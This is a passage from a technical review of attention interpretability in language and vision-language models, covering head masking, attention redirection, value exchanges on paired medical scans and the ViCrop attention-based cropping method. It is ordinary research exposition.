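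Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted attention weights that the rest of the network would never have produced. A network's attention is trained together with its other parts, so changing the attention weights alone tests a system that nobody trained. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one, and that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

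Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models that gave the same answers with different attention weights, though these weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. To check whether the new weights still marked useful words, they tested them in a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

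Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether the explanation must be plausible or must faithfully describe how the model reached that output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants a faithful explanation should use methods designed to measure each input's effect on the output. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

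### How much a token contributes

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution using the length of its vector as well as its attention weight. Let f(x) be the token's value vector after the layer's output projection, and let a be its attention weight. The token adds a·f(x) to the result, and the length of that product is its contribution. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8.

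They applied this to BERT, a language model that uses a special token to separate passages. BERT's heads give this separator very large weights, but the separator's vectors tend to be short where the weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The heads therefore take little from it. This would explain an earlier finding that changing these weights hardly affects BERT's predictions.

Attention sinks in images may work similarly, with a large weight on an empty corner adding little to the output. Conversely, *Focus Matters* (2026) examines vision encoders in which patches with little attention can contribute far more than their weights suggest.

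The length of a vector still does not indicate its content. In the invented example with the lettering, the value vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally long but favour different answers. To test whether content matters, researchers have to change what is at a location without changing the location.

### The same patient with and without a contrast agent

Zhao and colleagues did this with pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one plain and one taken after the patient received a contrast agent. This substance makes certain tissues stand out, so the enhanced scan can show a tumour much more clearly, though the anatomy is in the same place in both. In one liver case, a model asked about the number of tumours answered "solitary" from the plain scan and, correctly, "multiple" from the enhanced one.

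The pairs covered liver CT, brain MRI and breast MRI. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B and MedGemma-4B on both kinds of scan, then selected the questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one. They averaged attention over all heads and all generated tokens, and compared the attention maps for the two scans layer by layer.

Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. On the brain and breast scans, it averaged between 0.69 and 0.74. The share of attention that went to the image was also nearly the same in both runs.

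It is hard to tell whether a similarity of 0.7 is high. Attention weights are never negative, which raises the similarity even between unrelated maps. If the weights in two unrelated maps were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, their similarity would be about 0.75 (the average product, 1/4, divided by the average square, 1/3). Real attention is usually more uneven, which lowers that figure, so the paired maps may well be more alike than unrelated maps would be. But the paper gives no comparison with different patients or different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticised Jain and Wallace for a similar omission.

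The questions may also have made the maps more alike. Many ask about a box drawn on the scan, which is in the same place in both versions and probably attracts attention in both. Averaging over heads may have hidden differences in a few of them.

### Exchanging weights and values

The main experiment doesn't depend on how similar the maps are. Zhao and colleagues ran the models on both the plain and enhanced scans and transferred either the attention weights on the image tokens or the value vectors from one run to the other, at every layer. The models' original answers were all wrong on the plain scans and all right on the enhanced scans, so each change in accuracy is the percentage of answers that the transfer corrected or made wrong.

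| Scans and model | Corrected by enhanced weights | Corrected by enhanced values | Spoiled by plain weights | Spoiled by plain values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT, Qwen3-VL | 22.4 | 37.6 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| Liver CT, MedGemma | 34.8 | 57.8 | 12.3 | 32.1 |
| Brain MRI, Qwen3-VL | 15.8 | 26.6 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Brain MRI, MedGemma | 22.3 | 46.2 | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| Breast MRI, Qwen3-VL | 14.7 | 41.7 | 13.2 | 25.0 |
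| Breast MRI, MedGemma | 21.2 | 54.6 | 9.2 | 32.5 |

Exchanging values changed more answers than exchanging attention weights in every row and in both directions. When only one layer was exchanged at a time, the middle layers had the largest effects. The pattern also held on liver CT, where the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-VL on plain scans and another on enhanced scans. Zhao and colleagues conclude that much of the difference that affects the answer is in the values.

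The weights still matter a good deal. On liver CT, enhanced weights corrected about 60% as many answers as enhanced values did, in both models. With enhanced weights, the heads combined the plain scan's own values in different proportions, which corrected 22% to 35% of the errors. If the exchange worked by redirecting attention, the models had not been attending to the best places in the plain scans.

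The values don't account for the whole difference either. If they did, giving the enhanced run the plain scan's values should have brought back nearly all the wrong answers. With Qwen3-VL on liver CT, this made only a quarter of the correct answers wrong. Giving it the plain scan's weights instead made at most another 8% wrong, so at least two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct under either exchange alone. Some answers may change only when the weights and values are exchanged together, but the paper doesn't report a combined exchange.

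In other tasks, where a head reads can decide the answer almost by itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model reading text from a picture. The researchers replaced the queries of 32 heads with queries from another run, which changes where those heads read but not the values of the image tokens. The answer switched as intended in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the same number of random heads from the same layers.

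The two results are compatible. When different parts of a picture contain different answers, which part the model reads matters a lot. In the paired scans, the relevant place was the same but looked different, so values mattered more. Neither experiment shows whether weights or values matter more in general.

### Whether any disturbance would have changed the answers

The way Zhao and colleagues selected their questions fixed the direction of every change in the table, because accuracy can only rise from 0% and only fall from 100%. The liver questions also had just two to four options. When a question has two options, any disturbance that makes the model abandon the wrong answer switches it to the right one.

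Many of the wrong answers also seem to have been only slightly more probable than the correct ones. Enhanced values corrected 57.8% of MedGemma's errors on liver CT, but raised the average probability of the correct answer by only 3.7 percentage points. Unless that probability fell on the other questions, the gain averages about 6 points per corrected answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because an exchange combines weights and values that would never occur together in a normal run. The values may also differ more between the two scans than the weights do, so exchanging the values could change more answers simply because it is a larger disturbance.

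A good control, which the appendix does not include, would insert values from another patient's scan or random values of similar size. If these corrected nearly as many answers, the content of the enhanced values would hardly matter.

It does include the reverse case, questions that Qwen3-VL answered correctly from the plain scan and wrongly from the enhanced one. On liver CT, enhanced values made 42.7% of the correct answers wrong, and enhanced weights made 26.5% wrong. Enhanced values therefore don't help in every case, which they might if they simply made the model more accurate. But the selection again meant that accuracy could change in only one direction, this time downward, because every answer started out correct.

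Zhao and colleagues also ran a noise test. They gave the plain run the enhanced values and added random noise to its attention weights, keeping the total attention on the image the same. The table shows the percentage of liver CT errors this corrected.

| Model | No noise | 25% noise | 50% noise | Enhanced weights only, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 37.6 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 22.4 |
| MedGemma | 57.8 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 34.8 |

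Even with 50% noise, enhanced values corrected more answers than enhanced weights did. The researchers conclude that good values help even when attention is unreliable. However, they didn't test noise with the plain scan's own values, so some of these corrections could come from the noise.

The noise test on the reverse case is more informative. Enhanced values alone spoiled 42.7% of the correct liver answers, but this fell to 35.3% with 25% noise and to 23.5% with 50% noise. The noise protected some correct answers, presumably because the heads copied less from the patches whose enhanced values were misleading. If any disturbance could spoil a correct answer, adding noise should have spoiled more of them. The breast scans gave a similar but weaker result, while on the brain scans noise spoiled slightly more answers.

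This is the paper's best evidence that the content of the values matters, and it also suggests that the content has its full effect only when attention is on the right patches. This evidence rests on few cases, though. The paper doesn't state how many questions it used, but the percentages fit 68 liver questions in the reverse case, compared with 237 for Qwen3-VL and 187 for MedGemma in the main experiment. The liver test set has only 50 patients, so many of these questions probably concern the same people.

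### Detail that the plain scan never recorded

Even if the enhanced values work through their content, the result doesn't separate the content view from the resolution view. A contrast agent adds information that the plain scan may not contain. A model given a plain scan might attend to the tumour and still be unable to tell it from the surrounding tissue. The resolution view predicts the same failure, but from small size instead of low contrast.

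The plain scans contain some usable information. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 68.5% of the liver test questions correctly from them. Zhao and colleagues trained it further with enhanced scans as a guide, and its accuracy on plain scans alone rose to 71.3%. So the model had missed some information in the plain scans, though the gain was small and three other training methods reached between 70.0% and 71.0%.

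Their training method also weakly tests whether attention marks useful places. During training, they inserted enhanced values at the patches that received the most attention, and the final accuracy was 71.3% on the same test set and 57.9% on scans from another source. When they used random patches instead, it was 71.1% and 56.5%. In a smaller version of the model, accuracy was 0.8 and 2.8 points lower with random patches.

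The paired scans therefore support the narrow claim that similar attention maps can accompany very different content. They don't show whether a model has the detail it needs when it attends to the right place in an ordinary photograph but answers wrongly.

### The amount of attention and its shape

An attention map that can't show what a model perceived might still contain signs that the answer is wrong. A common idea is that models hallucinate when they give too little attention to the image. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Looking Is Not Enough* by comparing layers within a single run.

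Researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, and it wrongly answered yes with a probability of 0.58. To see how the answer developed, they converted the internal vector at each layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer. Attention to the image was high while "yes" was becoming more probable, and it peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

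Cao and colleagues measured the shape of the attention map by its Laplacian energy. The common form of the Laplacian adds up the weights of a patch's four neighbours and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. The result is near zero where attention changes smoothly and large at an isolated peak. The energy is the square root of the sum of the squared results, averaged over heads. If four patches each have a weight of 0.25, the energy is about 1.2 when they form a square block and 2.2 when they are far apart.

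In the cricket example, energy peaked at a middle layer where "yes" had begun to rise. It was lowest at a later layer, the only one where "no" regained the lead. Cao and colleagues then examined questions the model had answered wrongly. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in 7.7% of cases, and the layer with the lowest energy did so in 43%.

These figures are less striking than they look. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a layer that favored one at random would be right about half the time. The 43% could therefore come from layers that don't clearly favor either answer. The 7.7% may partly reflect depth, because layers near the end usually favor the model's final answer, which was wrong in all of these cases.

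Using the measure to correct answers provides better evidence. Cao and colleagues subtract a fraction of the word scores at the layer with the highest energy from the final scores. For image descriptions, they also add a small correction from the layer with the lowest energy. The table compares ways of choosing the layers for LLaVA-1.5. The score is the average of the percentage of descriptions with an invented object and the percentage of mentioned objects that are invented, so lower is better.

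| Choice of layers | Score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 32.7 |
| By the amount of attention to the image | 30.4 |
| Always layer 20 | 29.0 |
| By the entropy of attention | 28.8 |
| By Laplacian energy | 26.2 |

Relying on the amount of attention worked less well than using a fixed layer, which supports the claim that the amount of attention is a poor sign of invented content. Energy did better, but the fixed layer gave more than half of the improvement without using attention.

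It is less clear that energy measures spatial structure. Doubling every weight doubles the energy, so a layer can have low energy just because it hardly attends to the image. A version that treated the image tokens as one long row scored 26.4, almost the same as the version with the grid. On questions about whether an object is present, the method raised accuracy by 7.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 8.6 for InstructBLIP, whose tokens don't correspond to places in the image. Sharp differences between tokens may be informative even when they are unrelated to the image's layout.

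### Heads that barely affect the output

Informative values don't guarantee that a head affects the answer either. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* that a head can carry rich information and still have a negligible influence on the output. Other heads may outweigh it, or the layer's projection may give its output little weight.

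They test a head by replacing its output with noise that has the same mean and spread, and measuring how far the direction of the layer's output changes:

contribution = ½ (1 − cosine similarity before and after)

They discard a head if its contribution is more than three standard deviations below the average for its layer. Contributions can't be negative, so this can happen only in layers where the standard deviation is less than a third of the average. The rule catches only extreme cases. Also, the contribution is a head's effect on one layer's output, which may differ from its effect on the answer.

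Among the remaining heads, Qin and colleagues found that invented content was associated with a shift in the balance between image and text in heads that combine the two. It had little to do with how many heads carried mainly visual information, or how strongly they did so. To correct the balance, the researchers multiplied the value vectors of image tokens by one factor and those of text tokens by another, leaving the attention weights unchanged. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.0% to 36.9%.

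Multiplying a value vector by a number has the same effect on a head's output as multiplying its weight by that number, so this result doesn't show that values matter more than weights. The change affected how much the heads took from the image but left the content of each vector the same. Some errors remained even when Qin and colleagues strongly favoured the image. They suggest that the encoder or the early layers had probably already lost the relevant information. If so, a larger weight only copies more of an uninformative vector.

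## Whether the heads that find the object also drive the answer

A head can have a clear attention map and contribute nothing to the answer. If some heads locate the object but other parts of the model produce the answer, the model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. To test this, researchers mask the heads that locate the object, or force them to attend to another region, and check whether the answer changes.

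### Heads the model needs for drawing a box

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* introduces visual retrieval heads, which attend to the evidence region while the model writes its output and which the model needs for grounding. The researchers find them with photographs, each paired with a phrase and an annotated box that the model has to reproduce. A head's score on one example is

score = (1/|Q|) Σₜ Φⱼ aₜⱼ, over text tokens t in Q and image tokens j in the box

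Here aₜⱼ is the attention weight that token t gives to image token j. The formula leaves three choices open:

- Q can contain the tokens of the prompt or the tokens of the output.
- Φ can add up the weights inside the box, or give 1 if the head's most attended token lies in the box and 0 if it doesn't.
- The final ranking can use a head's average score over all examples or the number of examples in which it ranks near the top.

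Suppose a head gives the box 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention from three output tokens. The version of Φ that adds up the weights inside the box then averages these three sums, giving a score of 0.2. The other version gives 0.67 if the most attended token lies in the box for two of the three output tokens.

The researchers compared the variants by masking each one's top heads (setting their outputs to zero). They chose output tokens, added weights and average scores. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO with 20 heads masked.

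| Model | Nothing masked | Random heads | Heads ranked by attention from the output | Heads ranked by attention from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 | 15.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.0 | 45.7 |

Masking twenty of the heads that find the object, only 1.7% to 2.6% of the heads in these models, lowered InternVL3-8B's score by almost 85 points. Masking random heads had little effect. The model's score dropped on all five benchmarks, and seven other models, tested only on RefCOCO, fell to between 5.0% and 21.4%.

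In all four models, masking the heads ranked highest by attention from the output did more damage than masking those ranked highest by attention from the prompt, though the difference was negligible in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 50 heads masked, however, the prompt ranking did slightly more damage in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. It probably finds many of the same heads but ranks them lower. The researchers regard the other two choices as minor, but in InternVL3.5 the 0-or-1 version of Φ left accuracy at 64.0%, a bigger difference than switching to prompt tokens made.

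No single head was essential. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.3% with the top five heads masked and 9.7% with the top ten masked. The remaining heads may compensate for the masked ones until too few are left. With the top 20 masked, the model still wrote boxes in the correct format but in the wrong place, so it had not simply lost the ability to produce an answer.

These heads also sit at similar positions in models that share a language model but have different vision encoders. Masking the heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B at the same positions as the top 20 in Magma-8B lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. The language model evidently determines which heads find the object.

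### Localization heads in the same test

The researchers also masked localization heads, which Kang and colleagues select because their attention maps are compact. In all four models, this worsened the boxes less than masking the same number of visual retrieval heads did. A model therefore does not necessarily depend on a head that has a compact attention map.

This is weaker evidence against localization heads if the selection missed them. Fu and colleagues showed that in Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the four models, selecting heads by shape mostly finds heads whose attention peaks away from the object. Masking those heads would do little damage even if the model depended heavily on the heads that do locate the object. The four models also did not include LLaVA-1.5, where the evidence for localization heads is strongest.

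The comparison also favours visual retrieval heads because they are selected using annotated boxes and attention recorded while the model writes a box, which is the same task that the masking then tests. Kang and colleagues' selection uses neither.

### Question answering with the heads masked

To test whether answers also depend on visual retrieval heads, the researchers masked the 20 heads found on RefCOCO and ran the models on seven question sets covering attributes, spatial relations, counting and mathematics with pictures. The table compares the drop in correct boxes with the average drop across the seven sets, in percentage points.

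| Model | Loss in correct boxes on RefCOCO | Average loss in correct answers | Average loss with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6 | 19.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 23.5 | 0.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.8 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.5 | 15.0 | −0.3 |

Every model lost between 9 and 41 points of accuracy on every set, so the heads found with boxes also matter for answers. These losses are much smaller than those for boxes, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly or work it out without the picture, but can rarely guess a box.

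The wrong answers were fluent. With the heads masked, one model's description of a banner changed from blue to "brown", and its answer to a question about a bicycle's colour was that the bicycle was not clearly visible. In these examples, the average attention map of the remaining heads no longer favoured the object. Masking therefore produces errors in which the model fails to find the object, whereas this report concerns errors that occur while attention is still on it.

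*Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes similar answers after removing the heads that contribute most to vision. The model more often gave answers that were plausible but wrong for the picture, such as a common kind of object instead of the specific one shown. This matters for the readout view because answers that follow language habits, like the one about the nano receiver, can also appear when too little information from the image arrives, even though they may look as if the model had the evidence and didn't use it.

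### Separate heads for naming and locating

A model could also produce a clear attention map and a wrong answer because different heads handle an object's location and its identity. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B. They took COCO photographs and made a copy of each with one object removed and the background filled in. They then ran the model on the edited copy, but replaced one head's output with its output from the original photograph. If the correct answer became more likely, that head carried information about the object.

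They measured this with perplexity, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable:

mediation fraction = (P_removed − P_replaced) / (P_removed − P_original)

If perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it and 6 after the replacement, the head accounts for half the difference. Schaumlöffel and colleagues computed this share for every head on 50 images, once for giving the object's bounding box and once for answering whether the object was in the picture.

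Most heads scored near zero on both tasks. The ten highest-scoring heads for each task had two in common in each LLaVA model and one in InternVL3.5. The top 50 had between 15 and 20 in common. That is well above chance, which would give about 2 in InternVL3.5, but most of the important heads still differed between the tasks.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports a similar split between locating an object and judging a spatial relation. The two tasks shared three of their top ten heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and two in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

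This division of labour could explain why a model locates the right object but answers wrongly, even if the heads that locate the object work correctly. Suppose one head locates the sign in the "moma" photograph and another supplies the letters. If the second head attends to the wrong part of the sign, or copies too little from the right part, the model answers "ama". A researcher who selects heads by how well they mark the sign will choose the first head and get an accurate attention map, because the error is in the second head.

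Finding an object's extent may also take less information than describing the object. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied tokens from inside an object into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within the object left LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization score at 35.3%, so the model did not need them in the right order to draw the box. But in InternVL3.5, shuffling lowered the score from 72.6% to 37.7%, which suggests that order matters a good deal in some models.

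The two tasks are not independent, though. Masking the heads most important for recognizing the object also made the boxes much worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. If so, a model that draws a correct box has at least roughly recognized the object, so separate heads better explain errors about the object's details than errors about what it is. The study measured only the effect of masking on boxes. To explain wrong answers, it would be more useful to mask the heads that locate the object and check whether the model can still name it.

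The answer format may also explain some of the separation. One task ends in coordinates and the other in "yes" or "no", and different heads may help produce each kind of token even if they use the same information about the object. With only 50 images, chance could also affect which heads rank in the top ten. Ranking the heads separately on two halves of the images for the same task would show how much.

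*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) offers evidence of a split that is less tied to the answer format. It reports that, in tasks where the relevant picture is one of several, the heads that attend to the right picture differ substantially from those that add recoverable information about it to the model's vectors, although both kinds are in the same middle layers.

### Redirecting gaze heads

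Gandikota and Bau tested whether heads that attend to the right place can control what the model describes. They selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with the comic strips described earlier. A head's gaze score is

gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where Aₖₖ is the attention that the last prompt token gives to panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. They call the 100 heads with the highest scores gaze heads.

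These heads also tracked the model's description of the image. They attended to the first panel while the model described it, and shifted to the next panel within a few tokens of the text moving on to it. When the prompt asked for the panels in reverse order, their attention moved from right to left. A hundred random heads showed no such pattern.

Gandikota and Bau then forced all of the heads' attention to the image onto one panel. They did this by adding a very large number to the attention scores of that panel's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other panels, before the step that turns scores into weights. They asked a question about the whole strip, and another language model judged which panel the answer matched best. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the chosen panel, where chance is 16.7%.

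| Number of heads redirected | Gaze heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Gaze heads had the strongest effect, but localization heads also redirected the answer far more often than random ones. So heads selected by the shape of their maps can influence what the model describes, even if the model depends less on them when it draws boxes. The way Gandikota and Bau adapted the older selection method may account for part of the gap. Redirecting all 1,152 heads produced almost entirely nonsense.

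The heads' target could also be changed in the middle of a description. The model kept numbering the panels in order but described whichever panel the heads were attending to. The method also worked on COCO photographs. When the heads attended to a chosen object, the model named it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads. For small objects, the figures were 61.7% and 18.6%.

The effect was much weaker in the LLaVA models, at 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The best evidence of control therefore comes from different models than much of the evidence on attention during wrong answers. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that gaze heads develop when training adjusts the vision encoder along with the language model, which LLaVA's training did not do.

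The comic strips also made the task easy in one respect, because each panel shows a large, distinct scene and an answer counts as a success if it matches that scene better than the other five. These tests show that redirecting gaze heads can select what the model talks about, but they don't test whether it would help a model read a small word that it already attends to.

### Random controls and attention from the question

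Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both redirection and masking to the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads using comic panels or photographs, with prompts that were either questions about a panel or instructions such as "Find the truck". They measured attention from the last prompt token, the question tokens or the generated answer.

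To test redirection, they showed the model a grid of four photographs and measured the probability of the correct letter. They forced the heads to attend to the correct photograph in one run and to a wrong one in another. No set of heads had a larger effect than random heads from the same layers. Among random sets, the difference between the two runs ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. A single random set is therefore a poor control, and both *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* and Gandikota and Bau's main comparison relied on one.

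This is stronger evidence against the claim that gaze heads are special than against the claim that redirecting them changes the description. In Gandikota and Bau's own controls, random heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking redirected 38.6% of answers, while the random heads in the table redirected 14.6%. The two tests also differ in task and scoring. A small trial by Kadir and Sonntag suggested that a weaker push may distinguish some of the selected heads from random ones.

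Masking gave clearer results. Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' attention to the image and asked a four-option question about what a photograph showed. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, then subtracted any fall that occurred when the photograph was unrelated to the options. In a second test, which used grids, they compared hiding the relevant cell from the heads with hiding another cell. The table gives both effects in percentage points, averaged over the heads found on comics and those found on photographs.

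| Attention recorded from | Prompt used to find the heads | Single photograph | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Panel question | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Last prompt token | "Find the …" | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Question tokens | Panel question | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Question tokens | "Find the …" | 12.1 | 35.7 |
| Generated answer | Panel question | 2.8 | 24.7 |
| Generated answer | "Find the …" | 2.0 | 21.4 |

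Random sets had almost no effect in either test. The model barely needed the heads in the first row, which were chosen with the method for finding gaze heads. This is consistent with the experiments in which Gandikota and Bau changed the description, because forcing a head onto one panel can insert information that the model would normally get through other heads.

Kadir and Sonntag also varied which tokens the masking applied to. In the most important heads found on photographs, blocking only the question and options from attending to the image lowered the probability by 14.0 points, while blocking only the last token had no effect. In this test, the heads copied the relevant information while the model processed the question, and the last token presumably got it from there. This fits the earlier result that LLaVA-1.5 kept much of its performance when Neo and colleagues blocked the direct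 path from the object to the last token.

The finding that models attend to the right place when they answer wrongly comes from attention that Zhang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, recorded from the position where the answer begins. If the information that decides the answer has already entered through the question tokens, attention from that position can be correct and still have little to do with the answer. A model could then answer wrongly because it copied too little from the image at an earlier position, even though it later attends to the right region.

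In Qwen3.5-9B, however, heads selected from the last token mattered about as much as the others. The number of tokens in the answer may also make a difference. A model attends to the image again for each coordinate of a box, which could be why attention from the output was such a good guide in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*. It has much less opportunity to do this when the answer is one letter.

### Necessary heads and wrong answers

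Most of these masking experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses, so they show that certain heads are necessary for answers the model would otherwise get right. Even a head that is necessary for all of those answers may not be sufficient, because later steps also have to use what it copies.

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* gives a rough idea of how much stronger reliance on these heads might help. Training a model to prefer its normal outputs over those it produced with visual retrieval heads masked raised box accuracy by an average of only 0.78 points across three benchmarks. Accuracy was already high, which left limited room for improvement, but the result gives little reason to think that most remaining errors come from using these heads too little.

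Few studies examine the same heads separately for right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found more attention to the evidence before correct answers, and they also tracked that attention as the model reasoned. The evidence's share of attention, compared with an equal area of background, fell from 71% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 61% in the last. It fell in the same way for right and wrong answers, so the decline doesn't explain the errors.

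A more direct experiment would mask only the selected heads in cases where they attended to the evidence but the model answered wrongly. If the model gave the same wrong answer with nearly the same probability, the heads had probably contributed little to it. If the answer changed, they had contributed something, and researchers could then examine what those heads copied. Masking random heads from the same layers would show how often such answers change regardless of which heads are masked.

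## Cropping the image by the model's own attention

If a model attends to the right region but answers wrongly, software can use that attention to crop the picture and let the model try again. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea into a group of methods called ViCrop (visual cropping). The methods need no training or annotated boxes because they use the model's own internal values to choose where to crop.

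### Scoring the patches

ViCrop starts by giving each patch an importance score. Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of score.

The first is relative attention, which they also used to compare right and wrong answers. They take it from one layer, which they chose using a small set of TextVQA questions.

The second is gradient-weighted attention, which doesn't need the extra run with a generic instruction. Let v be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its most probable first answer token. The gradient ∂v/∂a measures how much v would rise if the attention weight a increased slightly. The score is

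importance = a × max(0, ∂v/∂a)

An attention sink can have a large weight but a gradient close to zero, because the answer hardly depends on it. In an invented example, a sink with a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.03, while a patch on the lettering with a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 2 scores 0.1. Patches with a negative gradient score 0, since more attention to them would make the model less certain. Because v refers to the model's own first token, the score favours patches that support whatever the model is about to answer, even if that answer is wrong.

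The third score, the input gradient, measures how strongly v depends on the colour of each pixel, without using attention. The gradient can be high in uniform areas such as a blue sky, so the method keeps only pixels near edges before averaging within each patch.

### Choosing the window

The software then slides square windows of six sizes over the scores. The sizes range from 1 to 2 times the model's input size (336 to 672 pixels a side in the original picture for LLaVA-1.5). For each size, it finds the position with the highest total score. It then subtracts the average total of the adjacent positions from that score and chooses the window with the largest difference.

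Here is an invented map with an object in four patches:

```
1  1  1  1  1
1  1  1  1  1
1  1  6  6  1
1  1  6  6  1
1  1  1  1  1
```

| Window in patches | Highest total | Average of adjacent positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 by 2 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 by 3 | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| 4 by 4 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The 2-by-2 window wins because it fits the object exactly, and moving it by one patch in any direction loses half of the object. The 4-by-4 window has the highest total, but it contains the object wherever it is placed. (The 3-by-3 window has several equally good positions, and the table uses the one in the centre of the grid.)

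Finally, the software resizes the crop to the model's input size, encodes it and appends its image tokens to those of the full picture. LLaVA-1.5 then receives 1,152 image tokens instead of 576.

Cropping enlarges objects more in larger pictures. In an average TextVQA photograph, the smallest window enlarges an object covering 0.5% of the image from about three patches to about 20, while the largest window enlarges it to about five. GQA pictures average only 578 by 482 pixels, so even the smallest window covers 40% of a picture that size and enlarges objects much less.

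Pictures in V\*, the set of questions about small objects, average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. An object 60 pixels wide shrinks to about 9 pixels in LLaVA-1.5's input, and the model may not be able to find it. For this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues add a first stage in which they divide the picture into roughly square blocks of less than 1,024 pixels a side, compute the scores for each block separately, and join the resulting maps. They then choose one window on the combined map. An average picture could yield six blocks of about 749 by 791 pixels, and the same object would then be about 25 pixels wide in the model's input.

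### Accuracy on LLaVA-1.5

The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent.

| Benchmark | No crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 47.8 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| V\* (small objects in large pictures) | 42.4 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 16.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
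| AOKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 59.0 | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 75.6 | 76.5 | 76.1 |

The gains are large on the two benchmarks with the smallest details and small elsewhere. The input gradient scored lower, at 51.7% on TextVQA and 46.1% on V\*.

On TextVQA, cropping by attention gives about half the improvement of cropping to the true region. Attention crops raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 7 to 8 points, while crops of the true region raised it by about 17 on a slightly smaller set of the same questions. Averaging relative attention over all layers, instead of choosing one, gave 55.5%, so the choice of layer hardly matters for cropping. Presumably the map only has to be roughly right when the window is at least 336 pixels wide.

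The V\* gain depends mostly on the two-stage step. Of the 191 questions in V\*, the model answered 81 correctly without a crop, 91 (47.6%) with a simple relative-attention crop and 119 with the two-stage version.

Two other groups ran ViCrop on the same model and found gains on V\* smaller than 20 points. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, measured a rise from 48.7% to 56.0%. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Catching the Details*, switched off the two-stage step and measured a rise from 50.3% to 52.4%. The scores without cropping differ by up to 8 points across the three studies, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed.

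### Crops by other tools, and the cost

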